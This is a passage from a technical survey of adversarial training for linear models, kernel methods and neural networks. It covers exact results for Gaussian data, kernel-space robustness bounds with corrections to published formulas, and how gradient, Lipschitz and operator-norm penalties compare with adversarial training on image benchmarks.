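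The clean error also shows double descent. As the number of features per example rises, the error climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training data, then falls again. The peak is near n = d when the training radius is small, as for least squares, and moves toward more features per example as the radius grows. In this setting the lowest error occurs before the peak, with more examples than features, so very large models aren't the best choice.

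### Classification with few examples per feature

In classification, the outcome depends on whether the training data are robustly separable. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate exactly when they are for Gaussian classes. For an l2 attack and features of variance 1, their condition can be written as

n/d < max over ρ of (1 − ρ²) / E[max(0, g + ε − ρV)²]

Here V is the length of μ, g is a standard normal variable, E is an average over g, and ρ is the correlation between the weights and μ. The numerator reflects how much freedom the weights have left to fit individual examples. The denominator grows with the share of examples whose attacked score is negative and with how far those scores fall below zero. For V = 1 and no attack, the data are separable up to about 3.7 examples per feature. An l2 attack of size 0.5 lowers this limit to about 1.5.

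Attack sizes are chosen in proportion to the class means ±μ, because an l2 attack as long as μ makes the two classes identical. With 400 features of variance 1 and V = 1, μ has length 1 and a typical input has length about 20, so that attack is only about 5% as long as the input. No training method can remove this vulnerability, because it comes from the data.

The plots always set the training radius equal to the test radius. Under an l2 attack, adversarial training has no effect on clean accuracy while the data are robustly separable, since it finds the same direction as ordinary training. Once the attack is too strong for robust separation, a larger radius raises clean accuracy at every n/d tested. A likely reason is that a strong attack pushes nearly all the scores into the range where the loss is almost linear. The weights then point along the average of y_ix_i, which is the natural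 estimate of μ.

Under an l-infinity attack, clean accuracy falls as the radius grows within the separable range, rises beyond it, and then falls again. The last decline is expected from the example with 24 weak features, because a large radius pushes the weights on weak features to zero. Robust accuracy can also rise with the radius over part of the range, because the model finds better weights by training against the stronger attack.

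Taheri and colleagues vary the training radius separately from the test radius. They train with the hinge loss and a very small ridge penalty, and test against l-infinity attacks of two sizes. The best training radius is usually larger than the test radius, particularly when data are scarce, and it decreases as n/d grows. A small training radius improves clean accuracy at moderate n/d, but adversarial training hurts it when n/d is large. With very few examples, the training radius has little effect on clean accuracy.

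For l2 attacks and features of equal variance, the clean and robust errors depend on the weight vector only through the ratio of its component perpendicular to μ to its component along μ. The training radius that gives the lowest clean error therefore also gives the lowest robust error against any l2 attack. For any training radius between 0 and V, the robust error approaches its lowest possible value as n/d grows.

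Neither group observed double descent. The errors fall steadily as n/d rises, at different speeds on the two sides of the separability threshold, whereas the error in regression peaks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what the best trade-off is for a fixed n/d, and whether some training method achieves it against attacks of every size.

### Can more data make things worse?

More data helps in these simulations, which use hinge- and logistic-type losses. Min and colleagues studied Gaussian classes with a linear loss and found that the effect of more data depends on the strength of the adversary. The linear loss keeps decreasing as the score grows, so each weight needs a cap, say 1 in absolute value. Adversarial training then has an explicit solution, in which feature j gets a weight of 1 or −1 if the average of y_ix_ij over the training examples is larger than ε in absolute value, and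 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 features with mean 0.2 and variance 1, and ε is 0.25. With 25 training examples, chance pushes many averages above 0.25, so the classifier uses about 41 features and has a clean error of about 11%. With 400 examples, the averages are closer to 0.2, so it uses only about 16 features and its clean error is about 21%. With unlimited data, it uses none and can only guess. More data raises the clean error because the averages more reliably fall below ε, which means the assumed attacker can erase every feature. The robust error falls from about 66% with 25 examples to 58% with 400, although both are worse than guessing.

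This is an extreme case because the attack is stronger than the signal in every feature. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi caution that other losses can behave very differently from linear losses.

### How many more examples robustness needs

An example with two Gaussian classes shows where Schmidt and colleagues' factor of √d comes from. Each feature has mean 1 or −1 in each class and a standard deviation s that grows as d^(1/4). The learner averages y_ix_i over the n training examples and uses the average as its weights. Each weight is then the true mean plus noise with standard deviation s/√n.

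With d = 10,000, s = 5 and a single training example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal. The classifier's error on clean data is still below 0.01%, because the signals of 10,000 features add up while the noise largely cancels. But an l-infinity attack of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the l1 norm of the weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that norm. The average absolute weight is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the average score by about twice its original value, and the robust error is close to 100%.

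| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 43% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 0.4% |

The model can withstand the attack only if the noise in each weight falls to about 1/ε, which takes a number of examples proportional to ε²s². Since s² grows as √d, so does the number of examples. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 features therefore requires 10 times as many examples for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

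With enough data, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this problem. The true means are the best weights for both, and their robust error is practically zero. Robustness only requires more data here, unlike in the example with weak features, where no amount of data removes the trade-off.

### What happens during training

These results describe the weights at the end of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies how the weights change during training. The model is trained against an l2-bounded attack by stochastic gradient descent, with one weight update per example and each example used only once. As d grows, the path of the robust error becomes less random, and a system of differential equations predicts it.

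For least squares, the equations show how adversarial training relates to ridge regression. Let q be the length of the weights divided by the root-mean-square residual, and let γ be the learning rate. On average, each adversarial step is a step of ridge regression with

learning rate γ(1 + 0.8εq)

penalty strength (ε² + 0.8ε/q) / (1 + 0.8εq)

where 0.8 again stands for √(2/π), and the ridge objective is half the mean squared error plus half the penalty strength times ‖w‖_2². For ε = 0.5, the penalty strength is about 4.1 when q = 0.1, about 0.46 when q = 1 and about 0.06 when q = 10. As before, the penalty weakens as the fit improves, and at the same time the steps become larger.

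If q converges, the weights approach the ridge solution for the final penalty strength. In the regression example with ε = 0.5 and a tiny learning rate, q ends at about 0.47 and the penalty strength at about 0.93. Ridge with that strength multiplies the true weights by 1/1.93, or about 0.52, the factor that minimized the robust error. When features are correlated or have different variances, the penalty shrinks low-variance directions most. With a larger learning rate, the final penalty strength can differ because the randomness of the updates affects q.

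For ordinary least squares with noiseless targets, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights closer to the optimum at every step. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees this for adversarial training. Even if the model fits every target exactly, each example's worst-case loss is positive, so the updates for individual examples don't vanish at the optimum and keep moving the weights. Sabelli derives the learning rate that brings the weights closest to the optimum at each step, and it goes to zero as they approach it. Computing this rate requires knowing the optimum and the data distribution, so it can guide the design of practical schedules but can't be used directly.

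### Gaussian assumptions and real data

These exact results all assume Gaussian features, or Gaussian features within each class, and a model of the right form. Taheri and colleagues also cover Gaussian features with labels that depend on a linear score, as in logistic regression. Their proofs need the Gaussian assumption, but their simulations suggest that the results extend to features with similarly thin tails. Proving this was an open problem when they wrote. The results might not hold for heavy-tailed features, or for features that depend on each other in ways a covariance matrix doesn't capture.

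The formulas also need inputs that are hard to obtain outside a simulation, such as the true weights or class means and the noise level. The simulations that confirm the formulas mostly use data generated from the assumed model, so they test the mathematics but not whether the model resembles real data.

The closest evidence from real data comes from neural networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy on datasets such as MNIST, but raised it when there were few training examples. Taheri and colleagues and Javanmard and colleagues both note the same reversal in their linear models. The results agree only on the direction of the effect, and a neural network's clean accuracy could improve for reasons unrelated to shrinking a single weight vector.

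## Do the equivalences hold for kernel methods?

For kernel methods, the equivalences hold against an adversary who can change the features directly. A real attacker changes the inputs, and the penalty then gives only an upper bound on the damage. That bound can be far too high.

### A kernel model is linear in feature space

A kernel method maps each input x to a list of features Φ(x) and fits a linear model w·Φ(x) + b. The kernel k(x, x′) is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). When x is a single number, the kernel (1 + xx′)² corresponds to the features (1, √2·x, x²), so a linear model in feature space is a quadratic function of x. It can separate the inputs −1 and 1 from 0, which no linear function of x can do.

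The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_2²), has infinitely many features, but training never computes them. If the penalty grows with the l2 norm ‖w‖ of the feature weights, the best weights are a linear combination Σ α_iΦ(x_i) of the training examples' features, so the model is Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b, a weighted sum of Gaussians centred on the training inputs. This kernel trick doesn't generally work for an l1 penalty on the feature weights, so the kernel results concern the l2 norm, which is its own dual.

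### The support vector machine theorem in feature space

Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to kernels by replacing each x_i with Φ(x_i) (Theorem 5 and Corollary 6). Suppose no hyperplane in feature space separates the two classes, and the adversary can move the feature vectors by a total of at most c. Then for every w and b

worst-case hinge loss = Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·Φ(x_i) + b)) + c‖w‖

The proof is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on the number of features.

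With the Gaussian kernel, however, the condition fails whenever no input appears with both labels. Some choice of α then gives every training example any score we like, so the data are separable. The penalized loss is then only an upper bound, as it is for separable data in the linear case.

Suppose two training inputs have opposite labels and are so far apart that their kernel value is practically zero. Their feature vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular. The weights a(Φ(x_1) − Φ(x_2)), with b = 0, give both examples a score of a and have length 1.41a. With c = 0.5, the penalized loss is lowest at a = 1, where it and the worst-case loss both equal 0.71. At a = 3.5 the penalized loss is 2.47, but the worst-case loss is zero because the adversary can lower each score only to 1.03.

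The penalized loss always equals the worst-case loss at the fitted support vector machine. At least one example there has a score of 1 or less, because if every score were above 1, shrinking the weights slightly would lower the penalty without increasing the hinge loss. The adversary can use its whole budget on that example. For other classifiers, the penalized loss can exceed the worst-case loss, so one of them may be more robust than the fitted machine.

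### From input changes to feature changes

An input change δ moves the feature vector by a distance that depends only on kernel values:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x)

For the Gaussian kernel this is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖_2²). Lemma 7 in Xu and colleagues' paper shows that if the right-hand side is at most g(‖δ‖_2²), where g is continuous, non-decreasing and zero at zero, then the feature vector moves by at most √g(‖δ‖_2²). Small input changes therefore cause small feature changes. The condition is weak and holds for any continuous kernel on a bounded region. It fails for the earlier kernel that gives every pair of different inputs a similarity of 0, because any change to the input moves the feature vector by √2.

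By the lemma, a feature vector under the Gaussian kernel moves by at most √(2γ) times the length of the input change. If the input movements of all examples total at most c, a penalty of strength √(2γ)c is at least as large as any increase in total training loss that the attack can cause.

This penalty can be much larger than necessary. In the two-example case with a = 1, the feature-space adversary raises the loss by 0.71. With γ = 1, an input change of about 0.37 also moves a feature vector by 0.5, but it lowers the score from 1 to 0.875 and raises the loss by only 0.125. The increase is small because the input starts at a peak of the function, where it is nearly flat.

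Xu and colleagues also need the lemma for the kernel version of their consistency proof. The proof pairs training and test examples that fall in the same cell. Because an infinite-dimensional feature space can't be divided into finitely many small cells, they divide the input space into cells so small that any two inputs in a cell have nearby feature vectors.

### A theorem that turned out to be false

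In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed a tighter link for kernels of the form h(‖x − x′‖), where h is decreasing. Their Theorem 14 says that the two adversaries can raise the model's output equally:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ c of w·Φ(x − δ) = max over ‖u‖ ≤ √(2h(0) − 2h(c)) of w·(Φ(x) + u)

*Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) gives a counterexample with the Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x). The left-hand side is then the largest kernel value between x and a nearby input, which is 1. On the right-hand side, the adversary can lengthen Φ(x), so the value is 1 + √(2 − 2h(c)), or about 1.67 for γ = 1 and c = 0.5.

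The proof assumed that, for any vector the adversary might choose, some sequence of inputs has feature vectors approaching it. But every feature vector of the Gaussian kernel has length 1, and the adversary's vector in the counterexample has length 1.67. The feature space also contains linear combinations of feature vectors, most of which don't correspond to any input.

The comment refutes only Theorem 14. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out that nothing else in the paper uses it, so the kernel support vector machine theorem, Lemma 7 and the consistency proof are unaffected. One direction of Theorem 14 also still holds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its left-hand side is never larger than its right, and this is the direction that guarantees protection.

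The remaining bound also can't be tightened for all models at once, because for any input change δ of length c, it holds with equality when the weights are Φ(x − δ) − Φ(x). How much the bound overstates the damage therefore depends on the fitted function.

### Adversarial training in feature space

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro and colleagues give each example its own budget in feature space and use the squared loss. The model is f(x) = w·Φ(x), with ‖f‖ = ‖w‖. If the adversary can move each feature vector by up to ε (they write δ for this radius), the worst-case loss is

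(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

This is the formula for linear regression with an l2 limit, and the norm stays inside the loss for the same reason. The fast solver also works here, with kernel ridge regression at each step.

When the adversary changes inputs, the training problem is still convex in f, but finding the worst change means maximizing or minimizing a nonlinear function near x, which is generally intractable. The feature-space loss avoids this search. It is an upper bound on the input-space loss if every allowed input change moves the feature vector by at most ε, because the feature-space adversary can make the same move directly. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only this upper bound, so the 2013 counterexample doesn't affect their result.

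Suppose f is a single Gaussian bump of height 1, with γ = 1. An input change of 0.1 moves a feature vector by about 0.14, so we compare an adversary that can change the input by 0.1 with one that can change the feature vector by 0.14.

| Input's distance from the centre | Prediction | Largest shift by changing the input | Largest shift by changing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
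| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.085 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |

The feature-space adversary can change the function's output by the same amount at every input, even where the function is flat. Training against it therefore penalizes the function's overall norm rather than its slope near the data.

Ribeiro and colleagues also combine several kernels by fitting a sum of functions f_j, one for each kernel. If the adversary has a budget of ε in every feature space, the penalty inside the loss is ε times the sum of the norms ‖f_j‖. Like the group penalty in linear regression, this penalty tends to drop whole kernels. The guarantee covers only input changes that move each kernel's feature vector by at most ε.

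### How large an input change does the radius cover?

Ribeiro and colleagues list the input changes that a feature-space radius of ε covers for five kernels, but only the entry for the linear kernel is right. For the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels, the derivation treats the squared distance between feature vectors as the distance, so the formulas have ε where they should have ε².

| Kernel | Correct limit on the input change | Printed value for ε = 0.1, γ = 1 | Correct value |
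|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x·x′ | ε, in l2 norm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_2²) | √(log(2/(2 − ε²))/γ), in l2 norm | 0.226 | 0.071 |
| Exponential, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_2) | log(2/(2 − ε²))/γ, in l2 norm | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Laplacian, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_1) | log(2/(2 − ε²))/γ, in l1 norm | 0.051 | 0.005 |

With the Gaussian kernel, an input change of 0.226 actually moves the feature vector by 0.316, more than three times the radius.

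For the fifth kernel, the polynomial (1 + x·x′)^m, the paper limits input changes to a size proportional to ε^(1/m). The guarantee requires every change within this limit to move the feature vector by at most ε, but the proof shows only the converse. For m = 2, x = 0 and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula allows a change of 0.37, which moves the feature vector by 0.54. The correct limit is about 0.07.

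These mistakes don't affect the closed form or the upper bound, but they matter when choosing ε to withstand a particular attack. For the Gaussian kernel and an l2 attack of size t, the radius should be √(2 − 2exp(−γt²)).

The protection this method can give is also limited. By the earlier condition for zero weights, adversarial training returns the zero function once ε reaches ‖Σ y_iΦ(x_i)‖ / Σ|y_i|. This ratio is at most 1 if every feature vector has length 1, as with a Gaussian kernel. A nonzero Gaussian kernel model can therefore have a guarantee only against input changes smaller than 0.83/√γ.

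### A radius that doesn't depend on the noise

As in the linear case, a user who wants accuracy on clean data can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that the targets are f*(x) plus noise of root-mean-square size σ, and write R for ‖f*‖. Let s be the largest average product of the noise, rescaled to size 1, with any function of norm 1. For Gaussian noise and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, s is about 1/√n. The mean squared error against the noise-free targets, measured at the training inputs, is then at most

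4(2σR/ε + R²)(ε + s)²

Setting ε = s gives a bound of order σR/√n. The corresponding bound for kernel ridge regression is 2(Rλ + σs)²/λ. It has the same order if λ = σs/R, but this choice requires knowing σ/R. Setting λ = s instead gives a bound of 2(R + σ)²s, which doesn't go to zero as the noise does.

The constants matter as well. For n = 10,000 and R = 1, the bounds are:

| Noise σ | Ridge with λ = σs/R | Adversarial training with ε = s | Ridge with λ = s |
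|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0048 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.024 |

The bound for adversarial training is lower than the bound for untuned ridge only if R and σ differ by a factor of more than about 14. Both are upper bounds, so they don't determine which method has the lower error in practice.

Ribeiro and colleagues also prove faster rates, such as σ²d/n for the linear kernel with d features. These rates require ε to be below about (σ/R)(d/n), so the choice of radius again depends on the noise level.

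In simulations with smooth and non-smooth target functions, adversarial training with the default radius had errors that fell with n about as fast as those of kernel ridge regression with cross-validation. On several regression benchmarks, it predicted as well as ridge or better. Cross-validation chose the kernel width for both methods and λ for ridge, but it chose λ from only four values, so a finer grid might have helped ridge.

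### Attacks on the abalone data

Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the test inputs of the abalone dataset, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from physical measurements. The table gives each model's R².

| Training method | No attack | l2 attack of 0.1 | l-infinity attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversary, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
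| Feature-space adversary, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversary, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversary, l2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space adversary, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius made the model more robust than ridge without lowering clean accuracy. A radius of 0.1 gave the best score under the l-infinity attack, but clean R² fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

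The last two rows are surprising, because training directly against input changes gave almost no more protection than ridge. The paper gives the training radius for these two models as 0.1 in its table but 0.05 in its text. If the radius was 0.1, the l-infinity model faced the same attack in training and in the test. Its score of −0.11 would then suggest that training stopped far from the best solution, because a model that always predicts the average has an R² of about 0 under any attack. If the radius was 0.05, the test attack was twice as strong as the one used in training.

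Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize, which fits the first reading. The experiment supports the feature-space method as a practical defence, but it doesn't show that the method would beat input-space training solved accurately at the right radius.

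## What do the equivalences say about neural networks?

For a neural network, adversarial training is only approximately the same as adding a penalty on the slope, and the approximation fails once the attack is large enough for the slope to change. Exact equivalences hold for the error rate, where the penalty depends on the decision boundary instead of the weights, and for models that are linear in whatever the adversary changes.

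A neural network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, max(0, t). ReLUs split the input space into many regions, and inside each one the network is a linear function plus a constant. A theorem about linear models therefore applies to the network only within the region that contains the input.

### A penalty on the input gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature rises. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, and the largest value of g·δ within a radius ε is ε times the dual norm of g. Therefore

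worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε‖g‖_*

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive this approximation in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and show that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples amounts to the same penalty at half the strength. When attacks are limited in l2 norm, the penalty is one Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalization.

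For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the penalty is εp‖w‖_*, where p is the model's probability of the wrong label. The approximation can fail even for this linear model, because the logistic loss steepens as the score falls. At a score of 5, with ‖w‖_* = 10 and ε = 0.6, the penalty is 0.04, but the attack lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss by 1.31.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, based a training method on the same approximation. The method alters the examples by one step in the direction that is worst for the linearized loss, then updates the network by one step to reduce its loss on the altered examples. Under an l-infinity limit, this attack is the fast gradient sign method. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, training this way raised accuracy on unaltered images from 90.79% to 91.36%. The new network also correctly classified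 65% of 1,712 altered images that had fooled the ordinary network. Since those attacks targeted the ordinary network, the 65% is a poor guide to how the new network handles attacks aimed at it. Shaham and colleagues also attacked each network separately and found the adversarially trained ones more robust, but these attacks again used a single step.

### A network with one ReLU

Take a network with one input and one ReLU, and treat its output as the loss:

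f(x) = max(0, 10(x − 0.1))

At x = 0 the function is flat, so the gradient penalty is zero. An adversary with a radius of 0.2 can move the input to 0.2, where the loss is 1. The Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, is 10, so a penalty based on it would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the true increase.

Moving the bend from 0.1 to other positions changes the comparison. In every row below, x = 0 and the radius is 0.2.

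| Position of the bend | Gradient penalty | True largest increase | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The three networks have the same weight, 10, and differ only in the constant inside the ReLU. A penalty that depends only on the weights would be the same for all three, but the true increase ranges from 0 to 2. Letting the penalty depend on the constant too wouldn't help, because the increase also depends on x. In the second network, it is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. In a linear model the slope is the same at every input, so one norm of the weights can describe it.

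Finding the worst change is also harder than for a linear model with a convex loss, where the adversary only has to compare the two ends of an interval. Suppose we add a second ReLU to the example, max(0, 30(−x − 0.15)). The loss is then 1 at x = 0.2 and 1.5 at x = −0.2, and is flat over a stretch in between. An attack that follows the gradient never moves if it starts at 0, and if it starts at 0.15 it ends at 0.2 and misses the higher loss at −0.2. With thousands of inputs there can be very many local maxima, and no known efficient method always finds the highest one. In practice, adversarial training of a network minimizes the loss under whatever attack the algorithm finds, which may be well below the worst-case loss.

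### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

The Lipschitz penalty in the table is never too small, so it can certify a prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, make the certificate tighter by using only the slope near the input. Suppose a classifier with smooth scores f_1, f_2, … predicts class c at x. The prediction can't change under any attack of size up to

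max over R of min( R, smallest over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R) )

where S_j(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_c − f_j within distance R of x. For a linear classifier S_j doesn't depend on R, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

In the one-ReLU example, the local formula certifies a larger radius than the global slope does. Suppose one class has a constant score of 0.5 and the other has score f(x), so that the first class leads by 0.5 at x = 0. The lead disappears at x = 0.15. Dividing 0.5 by the global slope of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.05. The local formula, applied after rounding the corner very slightly to make the function smooth, certifies 0.1 because the function is flat up to the bend. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local estimates of the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They argue that global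 constants are bound to be loose because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and its global Lipschitz constant reflects only the sharp changes.

There is an adversary for whom the global constant is exactly right, the one who may shift the whole data distribution by a limited average distance. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove that for any model with a finite Lipschitz constant Lip(f) of the loss,

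worst expected loss + gap = expected loss + ρ·Lip(f)

where ρ is the allowed average distance. The gap is never negative, and it is zero if the loss is a convex function of the input. The one-ReLU loss is convex, so this adversary can come as close as it likes to the Lipschitz penalty of 2, as before by moving a tiny part of the probability very far. The per-example adversary, who can't move any input farther than 0.2, still gets only 1.

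The loss of a deep network is usually not convex in its input. If we cap the one-ReLU loss at 1, the distributional adversary can't raise it by more than 1, but the penalty is still 2. Cranko and colleagues bound the gap between the two by comparing the loss with the largest convex function below it. For the capped loss that function is constant, and the bound is as large as the penalty, so it is uninformative. They also compared adversarial and Lipschitz-penalized losses for 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST and found them close, but these classifiers had random coefficients and were never trained.

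Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, which can be far too large. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and the next stretches the second by 10, the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together stretch no input by more than 10.

### Adversarial training inside one linear region

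Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, get an exact result by keeping the attack inside one linear region. There the network's outputs change by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. If the attack has an l_p limit of ε and we measure the change in the outputs in the l_q norm, the largest change is

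ε‖J‖_{p,q}, where ‖J‖_{p,q} = max of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1

This is the (p, q) operator norm. With a single output, J has one row and the operator norm is the dual norm of that row, which is ‖w‖_* for a linear model. For p = q = 2, the operator norm is the spectral norm.

Their theorem states that adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing this norm at each training example, under these conditions:

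- The whole ball of radius ε around the example lies in one linear region.
- The attack uses projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps uphill and returns to the ball, in the limit of an infinitely large step size.
- The attack maximizes the l_q distance between the outputs for the clean and the attacked input, not the usual classification loss, and p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

In this limit, the attack performs the same steps as the power method, a standard algorithm that finds a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either procedure finds the worst attack. For some pairs of norms, such as an l-infinity limit on the input with the l2 norm on the outputs, computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

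The one-ReLU example violates the first condition at a radius of 0.2, because the ball contains the bend. At a radius below 0.1 the condition holds, and the penalty and the true increase are both zero.

Roth and colleagues measured how far the outputs of real networks depart from the linear approximation as the input moves away from a test image. The departure was large in an ordinary network, but in an adversarially trained one the approximation stayed good across the whole ball used in training. Adversarial training therefore helps to make the network close to linear, which is the condition under which the penalty describes the training, at least near the data. Far from the data, it had no effect on the size of the linear regions.

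### Do penalties match adversarial training on images?

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They set each penalty's strength so that the penalized network had the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, then attacked all the networks with ten steps of projected gradient ascent. Networks with the spectral norm penalty at each training example were as robust as the adversarially trained networks at every attack strength they plotted. Penalizing the spectral norms of the weight matrices, without reference to the data, gave hardly any more robustness than ordinary training.

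The successful penalty has no cost advantage. It needs several passes through the network for each example, as many as the attack does.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared adversarial training with the gradient penalty, which takes less computation, on CIFAR-10, using networks with six convolutional layers. They varied the strength of each method and plotted accuracy against the share of test images whose predicted label an attack could change. Gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step adversarial training all gave nearly the same trade-off curve. At strong settings, all of them did better than Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on the gradients of the differences between class scores.

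It also made little difference whether the penalty used the l1 or the l2 norm of the gradient. That choice matters a great deal in linear models, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the two norms were almost exactly proportional in their networks. We would expect this if the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance.

The two studies disagree about the gradient penalty. Roth and colleagues argue that it doesn't protect sufficiently against attacks with many steps, because the gradient amounts to one round of the power method and is a poor estimate of the worst direction. The studies probably disagree because they tested attacks of different sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested at 0.5% of the pixel range, where a first-order approximation should work well. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3%. Roth and colleagues chose a radius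 just large enough for attacks to fool the ordinary network on almost every image.

| Penalty | Networks on CIFAR-10 | Result against adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the loss gradient (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | six convolutional layers | same trade-off, at a very small radius |
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian at each example (Roth and colleagues) | seven layers; Wide ResNet | equally robust |
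| Spectral norms of the weight matrices (Roth and colleagues) | seven layers; Wide ResNet | barely better than ordinary training |

These experiments are from 2018 to 2020 and use 32 × 32 pixel images, so they are weak evidence about the networks used in 2026. They also rely on attacks of limited strength, and a penalty can look better than it is if it only makes the gradient uninformative, as in the flat part of the one-ReLU example. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) still describes adversarial training as one of the most reliable defences, and notes that some methods that need less computation lost their robustness under stronger attacks.

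### A penalty on the decision boundary

If we count errors instead of using a smooth loss, an exact identity holds for every classifier, linear or not. An attacked example is misclassified if the classifier already got it wrong, or if it was right but the example lies within ε of a region with the other label. So

robust error = clean error + share of examples that are correctly classified but within ε of the other label's region

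In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) write the last term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter". This resembles the length of the decision boundary, but it counts only the correctly classified data within ε of the boundary on either side. The identity holds for any way of measuring distance.

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 15.9% and a robust error of 21.2% at ε = 0.2. Dividing the difference of 5.3 percentage points by ε gives a nonlocal perimeter of about 0.27. As ε shrinks, the perimeter approaches 0.24, the density of the data at the boundary.

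This is an equivalence in the strong sense, but it is less useful for training than a norm penalty. Computing the perimeter requires knowing each example's distance to the boundary, which for a deep network is as hard as finding the worst attack. The equivalence is mainly useful for showing what adversarial training favours. Bungert and colleagues also make the search over all regions convex by letting the classifier output any number between 0 and 1 at each input. Thresholding the solution gives an optimal region. This is practical only when there are few features, because it requires solving for a value at every possible input.

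If both labels are equally likely throughout some part of the input space, many classifiers share the lowest clean error. According to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), adversarial training then settles, as ε goes to zero, on one with the smallest perimeter, weighted by the density of the data. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (2024) shows that as ε grows from zero, the boundary moves as in a weighted mean curvature flow, which shortens a curve by moving its sharply bent parts fastest.

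Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study how far the boundary moves between the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean error, and the most robust classifier, when both can have any shape. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it may have corners. Both bounds assume that the two classes' densities separate at a steady rate with distance from the Bayes boundary. The previous rate was ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With 10 features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the previous rate gives 0.68, while the new rates give 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for boundaries that may have corners.

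With finite data, the guarantee needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, for some C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 10 features, ε = 0.1 and C = 2, this is 10^20 examples, so the result is informative only in the limit of infinite data.

Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier results in which robustness and accuracy conflict for linear classifiers. One is a problem by Nakkiran, who concluded that robust classifiers need to be more complex. The contrast is easy to overstate, because the trade-off in the Gaussian example with 24 weak features holds for all classifiers, not only linear ones. The decision boundary in that example moves only a little when ε is small, as the theorem requires, but at ε = 0.2 the trade-off is large.

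### Frozen features and linear transformers

Suppose we keep every layer of a trained network fixed except the last, and let the adversary change the features that reach the last layer. The model is linear in those features, so every earlier theorem applies exactly. As in the kernel method of Ribeiro and colleagues, this gives only an upper bound on the damage from input changes, and only if the allowed feature changes include all those that the input changes can cause.

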